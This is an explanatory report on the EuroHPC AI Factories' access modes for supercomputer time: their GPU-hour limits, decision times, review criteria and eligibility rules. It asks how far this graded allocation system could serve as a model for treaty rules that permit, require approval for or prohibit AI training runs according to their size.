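# EuroHPC AI Factory access modes as a model for graded permission to train AI

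## What are EuroHPC's AI Factories, and what is graded permission to train AI?

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a European Union body that buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. Since 2024 its work has included AI Factories, centres that combine an AI-optimised supercomputer with data facilities and expert support for users. Startups and other small firms can apply to train AI models on these machines for free. How applications are handled depends largely on their size. EuroHPC processes small requests quickly and in order of arrival, while a panel of experts evaluates large ones.

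Graded permission to train AI comes from a separate debate about international limits on AI. It means any set of rules that become stricter as training runs get larger. Small runs can go ahead freely, larger ones require notifying an authority or getting its consent, and the largest are prohibited. EuroHPC is not tasked with applying such rules, but it is a working public body with dozens of member countries that already sorts AI projects by how much computing they request.

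### Who runs EuroHPC

The Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the member states meet, set up EuroHPC in 2018 as a joint undertaking, a form of partnership under EU law. The Council chose this form because it can pool money from the Union, member states, associated countries outside the Union and private partners. The Union pays at most half of the total. EuroHPC now operates under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which the Council amended in 2024 and again in January 2026, and its mandate runs to the end of 2033.

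According to slides from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU)'s *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), EuroHPC is based in Luxembourg and draws about €4.1 billion from three EU funding programmes, an amount matched by national contributions. A Governing Board decides on strategy and spending. In June 2026 it consisted of the European Commission, 38 Participating States and three private members. Membership still seems to be growing, from 35 states in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a set of slides from a year earlier, to 39 countries on EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board*, a web page from autumn 2026. Twelve of the 39 are outside the Union, including Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The United States and China are not on the list.

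The EU held 50% of the voting rights on the board as of 2024, according to ETP4HPC, an association of the European supercomputing industry, so the states could not form a majority without it.

EuroHPC relies on an Access Resource Committee of independent supercomputing experts, rather than its board, to handle applications for machine time. The committee's members help write the calls, assign experts to applications, rank proposals and divide up the hours. Its domains range from astrophysics and chemistry to industry and the public sector, and two members cover AI, but none of the domains is safety or security.

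### How the AI Factories came about

In September 2023 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that European startups would get access to the Union's supercomputers to train their models. Running AI centres was not among the six objectives in EuroHPC's mandate at the time, so in January 2024 the Commission proposed changing the law. The Council adopted the amendment on 17 June 2024, and the Governing Board added the AI Factories to EuroHPC's programme on 25 July, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends its Work Programme* (2024). EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1732* gives 9 July as the date the new rules took effect.

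The legal definition is broader than the name suggests. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU)2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative for start-ups* (2024), the text that went to ministers for political agreement in May 2024, an AI Factory is an entity, on one site or several, with these parts:

- a supercomputer, or a section of one, whose main purpose is to train large general-purpose AI models and new AI applications;
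- an associated data centre;
- dedicated access and services for AI users;
- people with the skills to help those users, whom the factory has to attract and train.

A supercomputing centre can become an AI Factory with a new or upgraded machine. It can also qualify with its existing machine if it can show that the machine is powerful enough to train large general-purpose models. The centre must also open a one-stop shop where small firms can ask for help.

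The same amendment requires the Governing Board to set access conditions for the AI machines, including dedicated access for startups and for small and medium-sized enterprises (in EU usage, firms with fewer than 250 staff). Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible. EuroHPC set up three access modes to provide this dedicated access: Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. An access mode is a standing call with its own size limits, eligibility rules, review procedure and decision deadline.

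The industrial access modes (Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale) cover at most 15% of the computing time on an AI Factory's supercomputer. The Union's share of the time on each machine is proportional to the money it contributes and cannot exceed 50%. EuroHPC JU reserved up to 30% of that share for the industrial modes and up to 25% for a separate track for scientific AI projects.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* page lists 19 AI Factories and 13 AI Factory Antennas as of late 2026. The 19 factories are in 16 countries. The European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* describes an Antenna as a national centre that gives local users secure remote access to an AI Factory's supercomputer elsewhere. An Antenna has no large machine of its own to offer. Older documents give lower numbers (13 factories in June 2025) because EuroHPC selected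 the centres in several rounds.

The figure of 19 AI Factories is not a count of finished machines. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), a July press release, says EuroHPC is "overseeing the implementation" of the factories and counts the French machine Alice Recoque among twelve supercomputers already deployed. But EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), published four months later, says Alice Recoque is due to arrive in 2027. The strongest EuroHPC system in operation is JUPITER in Germany, which took fifth place in the November 2026 TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

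Even so, the AI Factories are not aimed at the largest AI models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, the amendment of January 2026, states that the most advanced of them will be able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models", so it adds a class of larger sites called AI gigafactories. EuroHPC expects a full-scale gigafactory to have at least 75,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, an AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, while the biggest AI Factories have about 25,000 advanced processors. The call for up to seven gigafactories had a deadline of 12 November 2026, and none exists yet. The Governing Board has to write separate access rules for them, so the three access modes and the comparison with a treaty apply only to the AI Factories.

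### Training runs and the units that measure them

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the model on a large amount of text, images or other data, repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce them. Post-training is further training after the main run, usually on much less data, to make the model follow instructions or do one kind of work well. The most common form is fine-tuning, which The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* explains as adapting an existing model to specific tasks. Inference is using a finished model to produce answers.

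All of this work runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. A firm uses 500 GPU-hours if it runs 100 GPUs for five hours, or one GPU for about three weeks. The three industrial access modes have limits measured in GPU-hours.

The scientific modes measure computing time in node-hours. A node is one server, which usually holds several chips. On a machine with four GPUs per node, 100 node-hours equal 400 GPU-hours, so confusing the two units causes a fourfold error.

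Neither unit gives the size of a training run in the sense that matters to most proposals for AI treaties, which count FLOP, floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single sum or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text thus takes about 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. (It is easy to confuse this total with a speed. "Exascale", the label for machines such as JUPITER, means 10^18 operations *per second*.)

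A GPU-hour gives a firm time on a machine, which it may use for a training run, a failed attempt, tests or inference. A FLOP total measures the computation in one particular run, wherever it takes place. Converting between the two requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak which a real training run achieves. Because faster chips do more operations in the same hour, a fixed limit in GPU-hours would allow larger and larger runs if EuroHPC replaced its chips, whereas a fixed limit in FLOP would not.

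### What graded permission demands of a developer

If a training run is small enough that the rules require nothing, a company can start it when it wants without telling anyone.

Under a duty of notification, the company sends the authority a description of the run and still starts on Monday. The authority can ask questions, and perhaps inspect, but the company does not have to wait for it.

Under prior approval, the company may send in much the same papers as under notification, but it can't start the run until the authority approves it. If the authority has not answered by Monday, the run has to wait, whereas under notification it could go ahead. The exception is when the rules treat an unanswered request as granted after a deadline, which makes prior approval similar to notification with a waiting period.

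Developers cannot apply for permission to exceed the highest threshold, because training runs above it are prohibited for everyone, whatever their reasons.

The authority also needs different resources for each step. To receive notifications, it needs a register and staff who read it. To approve training runs, it needs criteria and enough competent people to apply them without a backlog. Under a prohibition, it doesn't have to judge a run's merits. All three steps require a way to find undeclared runs, because a developer can evade any of them by not disclosing a run.

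The thresholds between the steps are usually amounts of training compute. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before it begins, and an inspector can check the estimate without understanding the model. But compute is only a proxy for what a model will be able to do. One draft agreement, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, would require prior approval for training above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^24. Training the one-billion-parameter model in the calculation above would use about one-eightieth of the compute at the lower threshold.

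### Allocating and permitting

EuroHPC's access modes also have steps, each with a heavier procedure than the last. But EuroHPC allocates free access to a scarce resource, while the authority in a treaty on AI training would regulate what anyone may do.

When EuroHPC turns down an application, the company doesn't get the free hours, but it may still train the same model on its own chips or on hours rented from a commercial cloud provider. In principle, it could even use the same supercomputer, in the share of machine time that belongs to the host country. By contrast, when a regulator refuses approval, the run is unlawful on every machine in the regulator's jurisdiction, even if the company can pay for the computing time.

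Allocators and regulators also refuse projects for different reasons. An allocator has a fixed number of computing hours and compares applicants with one another, so a good project can lose to a better one. A regulator judges each project against a standard and can approve every training run that meets it, or none if none does. An allocator deals only with people who apply, while a regulator has to worry most about people who train AI without applying.

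EU law keeps the two functions apart. The AI Act of 2024, a separate regulation, governs the development, marketing and use of AI, and the Council of the European Union presented the startup initiative as a complement to that work. The condition that projects be trustworthy and ethical affects eligibility, though it sounds like something a regulator would impose. A project that fails it gets no free computing time, and any legal trouble the project faces comes from other laws.

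EuroHPC's regulation contains something closer to a permit in its rules on gigafactories. A public governance body must give approval before a gigafactory signs an access agreement with an entity from a non-EU country, if the agreement might raise concerns about the Union's security, strategic assets, interests or autonomy. Approval depends on who the user is, not on the size of the training run, and the rule covers only access to gigafactories.

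Nobody appears to have proposed EuroHPC as a model for an AI treaty, so the comparison has to be based on the rules of each. EuroHPC's procedure was designed to allocate free computing time, with slower and deeper review for larger requests. Could it also work for a treaty that permits small training runs, requires notice or approval for medium-sized ones and prohibits the largest?

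## How much computing does each access mode offer, and how quickly?

A startup applying for time on an AI Factory's supercomputer chooses its access mode by how many GPU-hours its project needs. Researchers have a separate AI mode. Teams with very large projects, including some that train language models, can also use two general scientific modes, Regular and Extreme Scale.

The figures in the table below come from EuroHPC's calls and two slide decks from late 2025. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* is by Josephine Wood, EuroHPC's head of strategy and governance. *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, which provides most of the upper limits, is by the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC, an office that helps firms and researchers use the machines.

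| Access mode | Size of one allocation | Length | Time to a decision | When to apply | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours, fixed | 1, 2 or 3 months | 2 working days | Any time | Companies |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1, 2 or 3 months | 4 working days | Any time | Companies |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2,400,000 GPU-hours (higher on some machines) | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off | Two cut-offs a month | Companies |
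| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after a cut-off | A cut-off about every two months | Researchers, public bodies, firms in EU-funded research |
| Regular | 20,000 to 1,800,000 node-hours | 12 months | 4 months after a cut-off | Two cut-offs a year | Organisations doing open research |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000 to 3,000,000 node-hours | 12 months | 6 months after a cut-off | Two cut-offs a year | Organisations doing open research |

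The last three modes count in node-hours. In January 2026 EuroHPC had 30,324 GPUs in 7,869 GPU nodes, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). That is just under four GPUs per node, so multiplying node-hours by four gives a fair estimate of GPU-hours. (Regular and Extreme Scale projects can also use nodes without any GPUs, and for those the conversion means nothing.)

### The three industrial modes

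Every Playground project gets 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about two GPUs continuously for three months or about seven for one month. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), firms can submit a brief application at any time and choose a single machine. They don't compete with each other, because EuroHPC takes applications in order of arrival. It checks eligibility and technical feasibility and answers within two working days. The host AI Factory then helps new users get started.

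Fast Lane, for firms that already know how to use a supercomputer, has much the same procedure. Firms can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours, again on one machine, with approval within four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. The maximum would run about 23 GPUs for three months. The Barcelona host centre recommends the mode for first versions of a product, applied research and pilot deployments (BSC AI Factory, *HPC Access*).

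A firm that needs 7,000 GPU-hours can probably use Fast Lane, because EuroHPC's own description of the mode gives a maximum but no minimum. Both sets of slides, however, give a minimum of 10,000 GPU-hours, which would leave that firm with no mode to apply to.

Large Scale is for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, for at most one year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. It has two fixed deadlines a month, called cut-offs. After each one, a panel of experts evaluates the submitted proposals, and EuroHPC promises an answer within 10 working days.

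The maximum that a Large Scale project can request is less clear because it depends on the machine. The Czech slides give a maximum of 2,400,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 270 GPUs for a year. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a grant-search website's copy of the call with its 2026 dates, gives a higher limit of 4,644,864 GPU-hours on the GPU section of MareNostrum 5, the Barcelona supercomputer.

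That number doesn't fit with the rest of the call. Only 339,000 GPU-hours a month are available on the same machine, and applicants must divide the total they want by that monthly figure to find the minimum length of their project. The call's worked example puts the result at 12 months, but the correct result is 13.7 months, which is longer than any Large Scale project may run.

At 339,000 GPU-hours a month, the real ceiling on MareNostrum 5 seems to be 4,068,000 a year. The stated maximum is higher, at exactly twelve times 387,072, so EuroHPC may have lowered the monthly figure without updating the example. With that lower ceiling, the largest industrial allocation would be between 480 and about 800 times the size of a Playground allocation, depending on the machine.

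### Who can apply and what it costs

The industrial modes are open only to companies in eligible countries, and which countries are eligible depends on when EuroHPC acquired the supercomputer. For machines acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU's FAQ lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Armenia, Tunisia and the United Kingdom. For newer machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, users must be in an EU member state or a country associated with the Digital Europe or Horizon Europe funding programme.

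AI startups and other small and medium-sized firms pay nothing for computing time. Other industrial users can pay per use, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, published by LUMI, the Finnish host centre. Users agree to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, contribute to its events and submit a final report.

Granted estimates the commercial value of the free hours in a Large Scale allocation at $150,000 to more than $15 million. The lower figure works out at $3 per GPU-hour. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, by research team member vantuan5644, values 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina, the Luxembourg machine, at about $300,000, or roughly $1.25 per GPU-hour. Neither estimate is official, and the two cover different chips. Even at the lower rate, an allocation of 2,400,000 GPU-hours would be worth $3 million, a large sum for a startup.

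In June 2025 EuroHPC JU also gave priority to startups with certain awards from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU funding scheme. These startups had already been through one EU selection, and EuroHPC JU passed their applications without further evaluation.

### How long applicants wait

On its fifth anniversary, EuroHPC JU (2025) advertised "free and fast access in a few days" for startups and small firms. That description fits Playground and Fast Lane, which have no cut-off dates, so applicants wait only the promised two or four working days.

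With Large Scale, the ten working days only start at the cut-off. If a firm submits its proposal at noon on 15 October 2026, two hours after that day's cut-off, it has to wait for the next one on 30 October. The ten working days then run until 13 November, so the firm can wait 29 days even when EuroHPC keeps its promise. The longest gap between cut-offs in 2026 is from 31 July to 15 September, and a proposal that just misses the July cut-off could wait two months for a decision.

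This is still fast for an expert review of projects that might occupy hundreds of GPUs for a year. EuroHPC designed the industrial modes to be fast. *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, a EuroHPC JU slide deck from March 2026, gives the aim as quick access for startups, scaleups and small firms "with minimal administrative overhead".

### The researchers' route

AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects is the mode for universities, research institutes and public authorities. A company can use it only as part of a research project funded by an EU programme such as Horizon Europe, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). All other companies must use the industrial modes. The call covers research that relies on AI models, including developing large language models, on four of the older supercomputers: LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum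 5 and MeluXina.

Projects get between 20,000 and 90,000 node-hours, or about 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours. Even the smallest allocation is larger than the Fast Lane maximum. For smaller jobs, researchers can use two general modes, Benchmark and Development, which offer between 200 and 4,500 node-hours for tests and work on code. Both have monthly cut-offs, with a decision two weeks later. The Czech slides don't cover projects between 4,500 and 20,000 node-hours.

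The allocations last six months. EuroHPC's slides from March 2026 still list 12 months for this mode, but they also call it AI and Data Intensive, which looks like an older name, so the 12-month figure is probably out of date. The MeluXina award that vantuan5644 describes came through this mode and ran for six months.

There were six cut-offs in 2026, and EuroHPC promises that successful teams will have access to the machine within a month of each cut-off. A team that has just missed one can therefore wait about three months. Experts review every proposal, though EuroHPC's slides from June 2025 again make an exception for EU-funded research projects, which pass without further evaluation and have priority. The call page does not mention this exception.

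### Regular and Extreme Scale

Regular and Extreme Scale are for large scientific projects of any kind, from climate simulations to AI. Both give a project 12 months on the machine. There are two application cut-offs a year, and review takes four months from the cut-off for Regular and six for Extreme Scale. If the cut-offs are evenly spaced, an applicant who just misses one could wait ten months for a Regular decision and a year for an Extreme Scale one.

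A slower review does not always mean a larger project. A startup that needs 300,000 GPU-hours, or about 75,000 node-hours, would apply through Large Scale and have its answer ten working days after the cut-off. A university could request the same amount through AI for Science, where the review takes a month, or through Regular, where it takes four. The maximum can even be lower in the slower mode. A table in the Czech slides, apparently for Regular access, lists maximums per project of 220,000 node-hours on JUPITER and 100,000 on the GPU section of MareNostrum 5, or about 880,000 and 400,000 GPU-hours. Both are well below the Large Scale ceiling.

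Larger requests take longer to decide within the industrial track, but decision times also depend on the track. EuroHPC decided that startups should have an answer in two weeks and set up a review to fit. This matters for a treaty because EuroHPC's decision times are poor evidence of how long it takes to properly examine a training run of a given size.

Extreme Scale is also the mode for AI projects too big for Large Scale. In 2024, the EuroLingua-GPT project received 8.8 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5's H100 chips to train open multilingual language models, according to the German science news service idw. That equals about 1,000 GPUs running nonstop for the project's one year. The allocation is nearly twice the highest figure in the Large Scale call, so the three industrial modes do not cover the largest AI projects on EuroHPC's machines.

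### How much of the machines the AI modes can use

The caps of 30% for the industrial modes and 25% for AI for Science apply only to EuroHPC's share of machine time. That share ranges from 35% of total capacity on the smaller petascale systems to 50% on the larger pre-exascale ones, such as LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5.

If the caps apply to each machine separately, the industrial modes can reach their maximum of 15% of computing time only on pre-exascale systems and are limited to 10.5% on petascale ones. AI for Science is limited to 12.5% on pre-exascale systems and 8.75% on petascale ones. Together, the two AI tracks can use little more than a quarter of any machine's time.

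The host country allocates its share of computing time under its own rules. In Spain, for example, the Barcelona centre also directs users to the Spanish Supercomputing Network, a group of 14 centres that runs competitive calls three times a year.

The call's wording suggests that all Large Scale users of MareNostrum 5 share 339,000 GPU-hours a month. If so, a month's supply covers fewer than seven minimum-size allocations, and a single maximum-size project would use up the entire supply for a year.

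### Demand for the machines

The version of the Large Scale call that Granted copied in 2026 lists MareNostrum and LUMI-G, the GPU section of LUMI, as unavailable for new allocations "due to exceptionally high demand". EuroHPC tells applicants to choose a machine that is still open, so a firm can meet every condition of the call and still not get the machine it asked for. The Large Scale ceiling of more than four million GPU-hours cannot be reached while MareNostrum stays closed. In its call for researchers, EuroHPC also warns that some parts of the machines may be unavailable.

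One reason for the shortage is that most AI Factories do not have their new machines yet. EuroHPC's update of January 2026 sorted the 19 factories as follows:

- Six were temporarily offering existing supercomputers, such as LUMI and MareNostrum 5, until their AI machines or upgrades arrived.
- Ten were waiting for new systems.
- Three had proposed machines from EuroHPC's general programme: JUPITER, which was about to enter production, Daedalus in Greece, which was under installation, and Alice Recoque, which EuroHPC was still buying.

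Firms and researchers across Europe were therefore applying for time on a small number of older machines, where the AI tracks have only a minority share. EuroHPC expected JUPITER, Daedalus and the Swedish machine Arrhenius to add 27,104 GPUs, which would nearly double the total. It also signed a contract in January 2026 to upgrade MareNostrum 5 with newer GPUs for AI work (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The added capacity may not shorten the queues, because demand may well grow too.

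Demand from small firms appears strong, though the evidence is indirect. FFplus, a programme that supports startups and small firms developing generative AI on supercomputers, limited one of its recent calls to 250 proposals. It received all 250 in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, the supercomputing centre of Galicia in Spain. FFplus isn't one of the access modes, so we can't infer from this how many firms apply to EuroHPC for machine time or what share succeed.

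### Awards and actual waiting times

EuroHPC's totals for awards mostly combine all modes. Between December 2021 and January 2026 it awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of 62,000 each. The average hides a very uneven distribution, as a breakdown that EuroHPC JU presented in November 2024 makes clear:

| Access mode | Projects | Node-hours awarded | Average per project |
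| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme Scale | 75 | 63 million | 840,000 |
| Regular | 189 | 26 million | about 138,000 |
| AI and Data-Intensive Applications | 25 | 1 million | 40,000 |

Only about 1% of these hours went through the dedicated AI mode of the time. AI's share was larger than that, because EuroLingua-GPT got its hours through the Extreme Scale mode. The breakdown also predates the industrial modes, which EuroHPC opened in April 2025.

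Before then, startups could win large amounts of machine time through a contest. In the AI Grand Challenge, which EuroHPC and the European Commission launched in 2023, four startups won €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. If they shared the hours equally, each got about 2 million, close to the maximum that the Czech slides give for a Large Scale project. A startup can now apply for that much on any of about two dozen dates a year.

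EuroHPC's call pages and presentations contain no figures on how many firms have applied to Playground, Fast Lane or Large Scale, how many EuroHPC has turned down, or how often it has met its deadlines. The obvious place to look is the annual activity report for 2025, which appears on EuroHPC JU's *Publications* page with the date 30 June 2026. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell whether Large Scale review is selective or whether nearly every eligible project gets its hours, which would be very different models for a treaty.

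Decision times for the two scientific modes can be estimated because EuroHPC posts the Governing Board's approvals of selected projects. The Czech slides listed a Regular cut-off in March 2026 and a provisional Extreme Scale cut-off in April. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page dates the board's approval of a round of Regular projects to 27 July 2026 and of a round of Extreme Scale projects to 17 November. If these approvals are for the spring cut-offs, which is not clear from the titles, Regular decisions took between four and five months and Extreme Scale decisions about seven. Both would be slightly longer than promised, though EuroHPC may have told applicants before it posted the decisions.

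None of the board decisions posted between late July and late November 2026 approves a selection of Large Scale projects, although eight cut-offs fell between mid-July and the end of November. Large Scale awards apparently do not need the board's approval, which would help explain how EuroHPC can promise them in ten working days. Outsiders therefore have no dated decisions to check that promise against.

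## What do reviewers check at each level?

Almost every project that applies for time on a EuroHPC machine must pass an eligibility check and a technical assessment, in which the host centre checks that the project can run on the requested machine. Small requests face no other test. Larger ones also go through merit review, in which experts judge the project's innovation, impact or scientific quality.

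The table follows the Czech slides from the National Competence Centre in HPC.

| Access mode | Merit criteria | Who judges merit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playground, Fast Lane | None | Nobody |
| Large Scale | Innovation, impact | An industrial innovation group |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Excellence, innovation and impact, quality and efficiency of the implementation | AI experts and technical experts |
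| Benchmark, Development | None | Nobody |
| Regular, Extreme Scale | The same three as AI for Science | Scientific reviewers and the Access Resource Committee, with technical experts |

### Playground and Fast Lane

Suppose a startup needs 5,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune a language model to summarise insurance claims. It applies for Playground access through an online form and briefly explains why its project fits the call.

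EuroHPC JU only checks whether the startup is eligible and whether its work can run on the machine it has chosen. If both are true, the startup gets its hours. Nobody assesses whether an insurer would find the summaries useful, or whether another startup has a better idea.

EuroHPC JU says a Fast Lane project can be ten times as large and comes with expert support from the AI Factory. EuroHPC applies only the same two checks, despite the two extra working days.

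This light review is fairly new. EuroCC Montenegro's *EuroHPC JU Big Announcement for Europe's AI Ecosystem* (2025) reported a policy update in April 2025. Before that update, companies applied through the AI and Data-Intensive Applications mode, which they shared with researchers and public bodies. EuroHPC JU (2025) sent every proposal in that mode to expert reviewers, whatever its size.

In 2024 the smallest allocation in the old mode was 7,100 node-hours, or about 28,400 GPU-hours, on Vega, the Slovenian machine. Today a company can get that much through Fast Lane without merit review. EuroHPC has therefore relaxed its review for a given amount of computing, apparently to give startups faster answers and not because it reassessed what such projects might do with the hours.

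### Large Scale

A year later, the same startup wants 300,000 GPU-hours to train a larger model of its own. It has to apply for Large Scale access, which requires more than passing the technical assessment. A panel, the AI Factory (AIF) Industrial Innovation Group, also evaluates proposals after each cut-off. EuroHPC JU (2026) still named this group in slides from June, so the arrangement has lasted at least a year.

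The group judges innovation and impact. EuroHPC's presentations don't define the two terms, but its 2024 call for AI projects had a criterion called "Innovation and Impact", which covered how innovative a project was and its potential impacts and contributions. If the group reads the terms the same way, the startup has to explain what is new about its model and what difference it would make.

Researchers face more criteria than companies do. A university that requests 20,000 node-hours (about 80,000 GPU-hours) through AI for Science also has to convince reviewers that the project is excellent and the work plan is sound. Reviewers don't assess either as a separate criterion when a company requests 2 million GPU-hours through Large Scale.

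EuroHPC JU describes the industrial group only as a panel of experts, without naming its members or giving the score a project needs to pass. There are no figures on rejections either, so it is hard to tell how strict the group is. Its "merit review" could be anything from a real competition to a quick check that the proposal makes sense.

### Scoring in the scientific modes

In AI for Science, EuroHPC JU combines a technical review with expert peer review of all proposals. The reviewers apply the three criteria in the table. Projects that pass get their hours in order of arrival, so a good proposal can still miss out if no hours are left. The call page leaves further detail on assessment to its attached documents.

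The 2024 call for the old AI mode shows how EuroHPC used to score proposals on the same criteria. According to EuroHPC JU (2024), applicants submitted an online form and a document called Project Scope and Plan. The process then had these steps:

1. The peer-review office looked for administrative errors. It rejected any plan written on an out-of-date template, though the applicant could try again at a later cut-off.
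2. The host centre accepted or rejected the project on technical grounds.
3. Two independent experts reviewed the proposal, which received a mark from 0 to 5 on each criterion, with decimals.
4. EuroHPC gave hours to the proposals that had passed, in order of arrival, until it had used up the supply for that cut-off.

A proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. A proposal that scored 3 on all three criteria failed because its total was only 9. One that scored 5, 5 and 2.9 also failed, despite a total of 12.9, because high marks for excellence could not make up for a weak work plan.

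The experts did not decide how much computing a project received, because each machine had one fixed allocation, such as 32,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5 or 50,000 on Leonardo. In the current mode, projects can get from 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours, so someone has to decide whether a request for the maximum is reasonable.

EuroHPC JU described the old mode as a fast-track process with "no ranking". A proposal with 15 points could therefore lose to one with 10 points that had arrived a day earlier. This mattered because the hours on offer were enough for four projects on MareNostrum 5 and just one on MeluXina.

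In its AI access mode for researchers, EuroHPC judges each proposal against a fixed standard, as a regulator would, but only until the available computing hours run out.

### What the largest scientific projects have to show

Regular and Extreme Scale have the same three criteria, but here the proposals compete for a place in the Access Resource Committee's ranking.

EuroHPC JU (2025) asks for "compelling cases" in its call for Regular projects and expects a project's impact in its field to justify the need for a large allocation. The merit test therefore becomes stricter as requests grow, even though the criteria are named the same. For example, reviewers might decide that a climate simulation justifies 20,000 node-hours but not a million.

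The National Competence Centre in HPC advises applicants to explain how their project goes beyond the state of the art and why it needs Extreme Scale rather than Regular access, and to tie the hours they request to scientific milestones. They also need to show that their software is ready for a machine of that size, since a program that runs well on ten nodes may waste most of its computing time on a thousand.

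ICP, a computational physics institute at the University of Stuttgart, tells applicants to list their algorithms in the technical part of such a proposal and state how well each runs in parallel. They also have to estimate how much memory and disk space they need and how much data will move between nodes. These proposals usually run to about ten pages.

Teams can make many of these measurements with a small Benchmark allocation, which requires no merit review, and use them as evidence when applying for a much larger one.

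### Projects that skip the review

EuroHPC JU grants an exemption from review both to startups with European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator awards and to EU-funded research projects. The exemption makes a difference only at levels that would otherwise require a review, which for the startups mostly means Large Scale.

The exemption's scope is unclear. Taken literally, "without further evaluation" waives the technical assessment too. But a host centre presumably still has to check that a project's software works on its machine, so EuroHPC probably waives only the merit review. The rule is even less clear for research projects, because the slide that exempts them also states that all applications will be peer-reviewed.

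In both cases EuroHPC relies on a decision that another body made for its own purposes. The EIC decided the startup was worth funding, but did not necessarily consider how many GPU-hours it would need or which model it would train with them a year later. Still, both bodies are judging whether a project deserves public support, and if EuroHPC trusts the wrong startup, the most likely result is some wasted computing time. Relying on the earlier decision seems reasonable for that purpose, though exempt projects also go ahead of others in the queue for a limited supply of computing time.

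EuroHPC also relied on an outside body for peer review until the end of 2022. PRACE, a partnership that had opened European supercomputers to researchers since 2010, ran the reviews on its behalf. EuroHPC JU explains that PRACE applied EuroHPC's own access policy and already had more than ten years' experience of very similar reviews. EuroHPC therefore kept control of the criteria, whereas under the EIC exemption it accepts a result that someone else reached using other criteria.

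Whether one review can replace another depends on what the first reviewers examined. An EIC award is decent evidence that a startup is innovative, but a safety authority could learn very little from it about the dangers of a training run unless the EIC had examined those too. If an AI treaty let one country's authority rely on another's approval, the two authorities would have to agree on the tests beforehand, as EuroHPC and PRACE did.

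The Governing Board awards some machine time by its own decision instead of through a competitive call. In October 2026 it endorsed the executive director's assessment in favour of giving machine time in 2027 and 2028 to Destination Earth, an EU initiative to build a digital model of the planet. The decision is in EuroHPC JU's list of published documents.

The law seems to leave room for such exceptions. PetaSC's *Discoverer Access Policy* (2024) for the Bulgarian supercomputer summarises the principles of the EuroHPC regulation, under which allocation should "primarily" rest on open calls that independent experts evaluate.

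### Ethics, civilian use and security

EuroHPC also sets conditions on what a project is for and who runs it. These are mostly eligibility rules and promises by the applicant, so they don't affect a project's score.

The law makes it a condition that AI be "trustworthy and ethical", and the AI for Science call similarly has a "focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence". EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls* (2024) describes the old AI mode in much the same words. But ethics is not one of the three scientific criteria or the two industrial ones. If anyone checks it, they probably do so at the eligibility stage. In Playground, that stage and the technical assessment together take at most two working days, which is enough time to read a declaration but not to examine a model or its training data.

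The 2024 call has the clearest rule on civilian use. Applicants to the old AI mode, including companies, had to promise not to use their project's results for military purposes. The promise would have covered a finished model as well as the training run. The rule did not require reviewers to check whether a civilian model could have a military use.

Under an early version of its access policy, EuroHPC planned to reserve up to 20% of its computing resources for paying commercial users, with no peer review (EuroHPC JU, 2021). It would accept only civilian applications and would exclude people and countries under an EU embargo. EuroHPC therefore treated security and merit as separate tests, and would check a paying customer's identity and purpose without judging the merit of its project.

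The rules on eligible countries largely reflect how the machines were funded, though they look like a security measure. Organisations in the United Kingdom, for example, can use the older machines because the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme helped pay for them and the Brexit withdrawal agreement preserved British access to that programme.

EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* define eligible applicants by where they are "established or located". Under that wording, a startup in Paris with an American or Chinese owner could qualify, unless the detailed rules also restrict ownership. Cineca's *EuroHPC Projects*, a page from the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, says host centres may further restrict who can use their systems. A firm could therefore be eligible for one machine but not another.

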